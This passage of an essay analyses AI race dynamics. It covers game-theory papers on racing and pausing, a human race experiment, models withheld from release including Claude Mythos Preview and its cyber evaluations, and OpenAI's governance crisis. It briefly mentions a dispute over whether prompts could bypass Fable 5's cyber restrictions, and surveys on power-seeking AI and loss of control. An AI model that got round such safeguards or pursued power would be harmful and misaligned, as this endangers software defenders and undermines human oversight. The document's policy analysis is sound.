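The published debate is mostly about countries, usually the United States and China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing, which they oppose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. In their account, people who favour racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that another country is already racing or probably will. If all of this is true, a country that holds back risks its independence.

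They often add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Which side is right depends on whether researchers learn more from newer models or from more time with each one. The two philosophers also point out that aligned AI could still start a war or help somebody seize power, and that the political work of preventing this can't speed up much just because AI development does.

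They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as it hopes. Dominating a rival may take a very large lead, and a large lead is hard to keep when other states can steal the model. They put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

They put this in their own payoff table, starting from a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the extra risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize may be smaller. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It does equally well if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if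 the rival races (1 against 0).

Their argument depends heavily on the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. On their numbers, restraint is the better choice if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, say from 60% to below 40%, though they warn against reading much into the exact payoffs. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. In 2025 they also thought there was no real race to AGI yet, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries.

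In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. They are answering critics like the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. They value a safe win at 1 and a disaster at −C, then calculate how large C must be before a state prefers to pause.

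When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and luck plays little part in who wins, their formulas give two thresholds for C. A mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a disaster is somewhat worse than winning is good. Below that, the states race. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only if C is at least 8.9. Between the two thresholds, the states are in much the same position as the developers in the 20% table, and each should pause if it trusts the other to. Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a bigger part.

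The 8.9 figure needs some care because the model is more about proceeding cautiously than about stopping. A state that "pauses" in this model takes every precaution but stays in the competition, and at these settings it still beats a racing rival 18% of the time. If only one state pauses, the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%, entirely because that state might still win. A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning, so the risk would stay at 15%.

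The model also suggests that a state that is behind can be harder to persuade to pause than one that is ahead. If one state leads by 0.3 on the model's scale, it prefers to pause however small C is, because it will probably win anyway. The other state still races unless C is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Their model allows only two players and one decision each, and the 15% comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

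The paper's evidence that C is rising consists of open letters, opinion polls and government summits, such as the 2023 meeting at which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI. This shows that people are worried, but not that any government thinks a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

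In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without calculating thresholds, that a country which races may be overtaken even if it started the race, may provoke a war, or may lose control of the AI it builds. A country can count its rival's missiles but not measure its AI capability, so two governments might go to war with each expecting to win. The researchers also see reasons to doubt this would happen. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. Unfortunately, those leaders are also unlikely to worry about losing control of it.

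This fits awkwardly with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that complete ignorance is safest, but their model does not include war. Between nuclear powers, uncertainty about who is ahead might cause fear as well as caution. Anyone deciding how much developers should reveal about their progress would have to weigh the fear against the caution, and neither paper says which is bigger.

The argument depends most on the third danger. If people can reliably control superintelligence, a race still risks defeat and war, but countries have run those risks before and sometimes thought them worth it. If people can't control it, even the winner loses. Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know whether people can, and they accept that the question is still controversial. They report that 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They advise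 the United States to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. That advice also depends on their judgement that China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence. The American president, whom they quote as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", seems to see things differently.

These arguments don't fully apply to companies. A company that loses a race may go bankrupt, but nobody conquers it, so it might seem freer than a state to hold back. But its investors can sell their shares or replace its chief executive long before anyone builds superintelligence. Companies are also subject to governments, which could change the payoffs for all of them at once.

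### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that players work out their best reply. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company in a technological race. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each. A winner then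 risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round onward, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers had also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand by having each person pick one of six gambles, to affect how often they chose unsafe. The choice of gamble didn't predict behaviour in the race.

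The game's rules may partly explain why the threat made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. The other player needs only one unsafe move to finish half a step ahead and take the 100 points. Even in the harshest group, that move carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. A player who makes it can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout and tying. Whether an AI developer would also benefit from skipping one test depends on how much it would gain and how dangerous skipping the test is.

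Neither prediction was confirmed, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and findings from that kind of search are more tentative. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. If a player had just chosen safe, the odds that they would choose unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high when their opponent had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

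The experiment gives weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, than for the effect of an unsafe rival. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But in the detailed analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter only when both players had just chosen safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers stopped accounting for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

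The researchers also simulated a population in which players imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it was to start safe and then copy. The opening move matters a lot because two copiers who both start safe stay safe.

The 100-point prize was worth £2, so the experiment can't show how often a company with billions of dollars invested would cut corners. Larger stakes could encourage risk because a company has more to gain by winning, or discourage it because a company has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to consider. In the experiment, only a winner who had taken risks could lose anything, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone, including a developer who had been careful. The players never faced that shared danger, which makes restraint worthwhile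 in the other models.

The experiment suggests that racing doesn't require unusual people. The participants had no investors or national loyalties at stake, most had little to gain, and their taste for risk made no measurable difference, yet they chose the unsafe option more than half the time. We can reasonably expect some of the same copying among companies. But after every round the players saw exactly what their rival had chosen and how much risk it had built up. A company can see a competitor's new model, but it usually has to guess how much safety work went into it. If it guesses too low, it may cut back on safety to keep up with a rival that hasn't done so.

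## Models held back from release: GPT-2, the chatbots before ChatGPT, and Claude Mythos Preview

In the race models, a developer that holds back risks losing to one that doesn't. Real developers take that risk most visibly when they finish a model and don't release it. OpenAI did this in 2019, Google and Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, and Anthropic again in April 2026. We know roughly when someone else caught up in each case, so we can estimate how long the developer's choice delayed public access. Unlike a pause in training, withholding a model doesn't stop the developer from using it or building the next one.

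### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write several coherent paragraphs in a row, which was impressive at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would withhold the trained model because it worried about malicious uses, and would publish a much smaller version as an experiment. Six months later, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

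In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release, putting out larger and larger versions and studying the effects as it went. The version released in February had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

But OpenAI had also published a paper on GPT-2, so other people could build their own. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. None of them had published a full-size version yet, but on 22 August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

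OpenAI therefore withheld its full model for nearly nine months, but the public had access to a model of that size after about six. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

The delay would probably have been shorter if others hadn't followed OpenAI's lead. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model, and withheld the large versions. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its model about as big as those already public. If the Grover team had published everything in May, the public would have waited three months instead of six. OpenAI says the Grover team and the company Hugging Face explicitly adopted its approach, though the other groups might have been careful anyway.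 Groups also gave up very little by holding back, because there was little money in large language models in 2019.

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, hand-picked from its better ones. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

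OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. That could mean the staged release worked or that there was little misuse to prevent. The second seems more likely, since the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one before it. In a later Cornell survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, text from the 774-million version 6.72, and text from the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is a little dangerous as a general rule, because a developer that compares each version only with the last may find every increase acceptable and eventually release a model it would have refused to release without the intermediate versions.

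OpenAI didn't publish the parameters of its next large model, GPT-3, in 2020. Instead, it hosted the model and sold access, which let it keep the control that a staged release gives up. Selling access also brought in revenue, which would make withholding a later model much more expensive.

### LaMDA, the first Claude and ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA at its developer conference on 18 May 2021. LaMDA answered questions as if it were the planet Pluto and then a paper aeroplane. Google published a technical paper on LaMDA in January 2022 but did not release the chatbot to the public. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try three narrow demonstrations, including one limited to conversations about dogs.

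Google had both ethical and commercial reasons for caution. The Wall Street Journal later reported that its executives had turned down requests to open the chatbot to outsiders, at least once because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Google also made most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. It is hard to say how much of this caution involved giving something up for the sake of safety.

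Anthropic's case is clearer. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, and it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It later wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In other words, Anthropic didn't want to push the public frontier forward itself, and it no longer had that reason to wait once another developer had done so.

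OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. According to the New York Times, some of OpenAI's leaders had wanted a chatbot out quickly because they feared that rivals would release one first. If so, Google's and Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI, their most important competitor. OpenAI couldn't tell how long they meant to wait, and it acted as though they might not wait at all.

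Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. On 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a lighter version of LaMDA. Two days later its parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Google's worry about its reputation had evidently been reasonable, but the company still opened Bard to the first members of the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic had begun offering Claude to businesses a week earlier, on 14 March, and opened its own chat site to the public in July.

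Whether Google and Anthropic delayed public chatbots depends on what they could have released, and when. If LaMDA was ready on the day Google showed it, Google's caution delayed a public chatbot by at most 18 months, the time until ChatGPT's release. But LaMDA probably wasn't ready, because a chatbot that does well in a demonstration can still give embarrassing answers when millions of people try to break it, and Google was still working on LaMDA's safety and accuracy when it published the paper in January 2022. Counting from then, the maximum delay is ten months. For Anthropic, the maximum is six to eight months, from the spring of 2022 to November. These periods overlap, so we can't add the two delays. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public would have had a good chatbot by then whatever Google did.

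Even these shorter figures may be too high, because OpenAI could also have moved sooner. The model under ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had sold access to related models for some time without realizing how much people would like chatting with one. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character.AI, which two of LaMDA's creators had founded after leaving Google, opened to the public in September. Neither caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT did that November. An early LaMDA might have fared no better, so some of the wait was due to products that weren't good enough and companies that misjudged demand. It seems believable that restraint caused a delay of several months, but nobody can show it.

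The months of delay may matter less than the investment that followed. ChatGPT's success drew a huge amount of money into AI, starting with a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that Microsoft announced in January 2023. If restraint delayed the first popular chatbot, it probably also delayed some of that spending and the progress it paid for. But once one company had shown that the public wanted chatbots, both cautious companies gave up waiting in less than four months.

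### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers with the same model could have used such flaws before anyone fixed them.

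Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. The arrangement was good publicity and could become profitable, so the old suspicion about GPT-2 applies here too.

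This time, though, an outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had tested the model. AISI runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

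### How soon others caught up

OpenAI caught up on this test within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates that report to 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The gap between the two models was probably shorter, since AISI elsewhere dates both to April.

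By May Anthropic also had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, in 3 of 10. The 6 successes are weak evidence that Anthropic had pulled ahead again, because ten attempts are very few. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. The second simulation is better evidence of a lead. On AISI's shorter tasks the two models were nearly level. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

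In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One of them arguably had such a model already. But a rival that hosts its own model can block dangerous requests, so attackers wouldn't necessarily get as much help from it, even if it were equally capable.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so the important date for defenders is when one of these models reaches the level of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models generally trail the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks,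 and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on simulated attacks. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

If that lag had held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of calculation because the lag was measured before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large jumps. Its caution looks justified so far. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, and found it the best open-weight model on cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, so its lag in ability was the main protection left.

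Anthropic's choice may have lengthened that lag, since developers who rely on distillation couldn't get Mythos Preview's answers. Compared with an unrestricted release in April, the restriction probably kept an unguarded model of this strength away from ordinary attackers for at least four months and possibly much longer. It had far less effect on when such a model first existed outside Anthropic, since OpenAI was only weeks behind.

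### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model of this class to everyone. A week later it released one, Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. With Fable 5 it gave up precision, so defenders' questions went to the weaker model along with attackers'. Approved users got the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

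The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of the new class of model's capabilities. A second wait began on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dispute seems to have been about whether prompts could bypass Fable 5's restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it a method that worked universally. Because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government first let a group of American organisations regain access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week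 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

Anthropic has since widened access to the cyber skills in steps. On 21 August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes can do much less harm than someone who can give the model instructions. In October the company set up three levels of access for security professionals. As of December 2026, eight months after the first announcement, the general public still can't use these skills freely. OpenAI also accepted some delay with GPT-6 Astra for the same reason.

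### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update with the same title as the announcement, gives the early results. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come mostly from the partners and Anthropic, but Anthropic also had outside security firms check a sample of the model's reports on open-source software. Of 1,752 reports that the model rated as serious, about 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as the model had claimed.

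Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs, but it admitted that it was adding to the load on people who were already overworked. Companies using a weaker, publicly available Claude model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. Many organisations, then, were short of people to do repairs, and a longer delay would have helped them only if they had used it to find more.

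Events in October 2026 showed how much a head start can achieve, although they involved other companies' models. Researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The security firm Calif says it found them on 1 August, according to Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026). PHP's maintainers published a repair on 21 October, after about two months of quiet work with OpenAI and others. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher, calls this close to the best case. But Amazon had caught somebody trying to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, and it saw widespread attacks on the day of the repair. Several European governments took websites offline as a precaution.

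The maintainers had eleven weeks to write the patch, but the owners of millions of websites had hours to install it. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes that quicker. Restricting a model gives maintainers more time to write patches but does much less to help the people who have to install them.

Rushed repairs can also break things. In November several American organisations suffered outages, and many people, including some in the government, suspected a link to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only one outage to AI, in which an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed during repairs. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft gave other explanations for their outages.

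The table shows each delay and how people used it. For LaMDA and the first Claude, the time until a rival caught up ends with the launch of ChatGPT.

| Model | Time held back | Time until a rival caught up | What people did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Nearly 9 months (February to November 2019) | About 6 months | Studied how convincing and detectable its text was, and how extremists might use it |
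| LaMDA | 22 months (May 2021 to March 2023) | At most 18 months | Worked on safety and accuracy inside Google, with small public trials |
| First Claude | About a year (spring 2022 to March 2023) | 6 to 8 months | Did safety research inside Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 weeks for most abilities; at least 8 months for cyber skills | At most 5 weeks on AISI's 32-step test; longer for open-weight models | Found over 10,000 serious flaws by late May; open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reported to them |

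## Rules developers set for themselves: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's promise to pause

In all these cases, the developer decided about one model at a time and could change its mind in response to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to set binding rules in advance. OpenAI gave a non-profit board the power to overrule the business and promised to stop competing under certain conditions. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Such rules are worth little unless developers keep them even when doing so hurts their business.

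### A non-profit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Under the terms described in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of the board could remove any director without warning.

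OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to a promise to feel no enmity toward a like-minded rival, which removes the reason to cut corners to beat it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause and the cap on returns as part of its effort to align its incentives with a good outcome.

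The promise had obvious gaps. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects shared its values and how close they were to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In the same charter, it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so it expected to compete hard until another project was close to building AGI.

### Five days in November 2023

After three directors left in 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three of them worked at the company. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Sutskever and the outside directors together made a majority.

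At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, reportedly found out a minute before the public did. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

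On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back, while Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediating. Murati, whom the directors had put in charge two days earlier, was reportedly among the executives asking for a new board. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

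On Monday the staff sent the board a letter. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless every director resigned and Altman returned, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. One of them was Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

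The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Many of the people who signed the letter had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he came back. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, which made the threat to leave much more credible. If the threat worked, nobody would have to leave and the shares would keep their value. This doesn't prove the staff acted for money, since many of them were loyal to Altman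 and the board had explained very little.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), staff also alleged in the letter that the board had said letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Yet employees had signed papers accepting that the mission came before their shares. The board had the legal right to put the mission above the company, but it lacked the practical power to do so, because a company can't carry out a mission if all its staff have left.

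The board could have destroyed OpenAI, but it couldn't have stopped the researchers from continuing their work elsewhere. If the directors had held out, much of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, which had no such charter and no cap on returns. The crisis did slightly delay one product, an online store for custom chatbots.

### What the board objected to

There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was a conflict between safety and profit, though people often describe it that way. Within days, press reports linked it to a research project called Q*, which could reportedly do arithmetic at about the level of a schoolchild, and to a staff warning that the project might be dangerous. But the board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour. Shear denied that the dismissal was about a specific disagreement over safety, and he was open to commercialising OpenAI's models with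 the board's support. So even if the directors had won, the company might have sold much the same products.

The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so it is not fully independent evidence.

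But sworn testimony from two of the directors who fired Altman supports the same conclusion. Toner and Sutskever testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year.

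Safety was an indirect factor. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct didn't help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. If the directors were right, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was being careful, so they couldn't restrain it. But these are accusations by people who had fallen out with Altman.

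The case is therefore a much better test of whether a board can overrule a popular chief executive than of whether a company can choose safety over profit, since the board wasn't trying to stop a model or slow down research. A board that couldn't overrule its chief executive over honesty would probably have found it at least as hard to order a long and costly pause.

Sutskever's reversal shows how the pressure worked. He told the court that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He also held a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to Reuters. It is unclear how much the stake influenced him, but he was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI and the only one who signed.

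### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's 2019 structure became an obstacle as the company continued to raise money. Investors in two funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not loosen the non-profit's control by certain dates. OpenAI at first planned to end that control, but announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep it (*Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, spent nearly a year in talks with the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, credits those talks with several changes.

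The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at that date:

| Owner | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit) | 26% |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

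The cap on returns disappeared, and every owner now holds ordinary shares. The Foundation can receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In 2019 the non-profit was to receive everything above the cap, so it would have received nearly all of the profit if AGI turned out to be enormously valuable. Now most of that profit would go to other shareholders, who have more to gain from a fast and risky success than they did under the cap.

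Whatever the size of its stake, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two attorneys general obtained. The Foundation also retains a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

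On paper, the board can still do what it did in 2023, and its duties on safety are clearer. The main weakness is that the overseers and the people they oversee are almost the same group. As of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also due to sit on the company's board. Under the terms reported in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors had to be off the company's board within a year. In early November 2026, just after that year ended, OpenAI's website still described the second director's move as upcoming, though the page may simply have been out of date.

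Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. The closest counterexample, the board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, hardly helps OpenAI's case. Parmy Olson doubts that anything similar will happen again. *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026) describes new directors who put the company under more pressure to deliver returns.

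Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit purpose. He sought Altman's removal and $150 billion in damages, to be paid to the non-profit. In May 2026 the jury decided that he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

### What became of the promise to assist a rival

OpenAI has never publicly used the charter's clause about assisting a rival. It came closest in the days after Altman's dismissal, when the remaining directors met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was not excited about the idea. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that he said in an earlier deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed excitement. He also recalled that other directors had supported the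 merger, which Toner denied in a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. Whoever is right, the directors were looking for a way out of a crisis, and nobody claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

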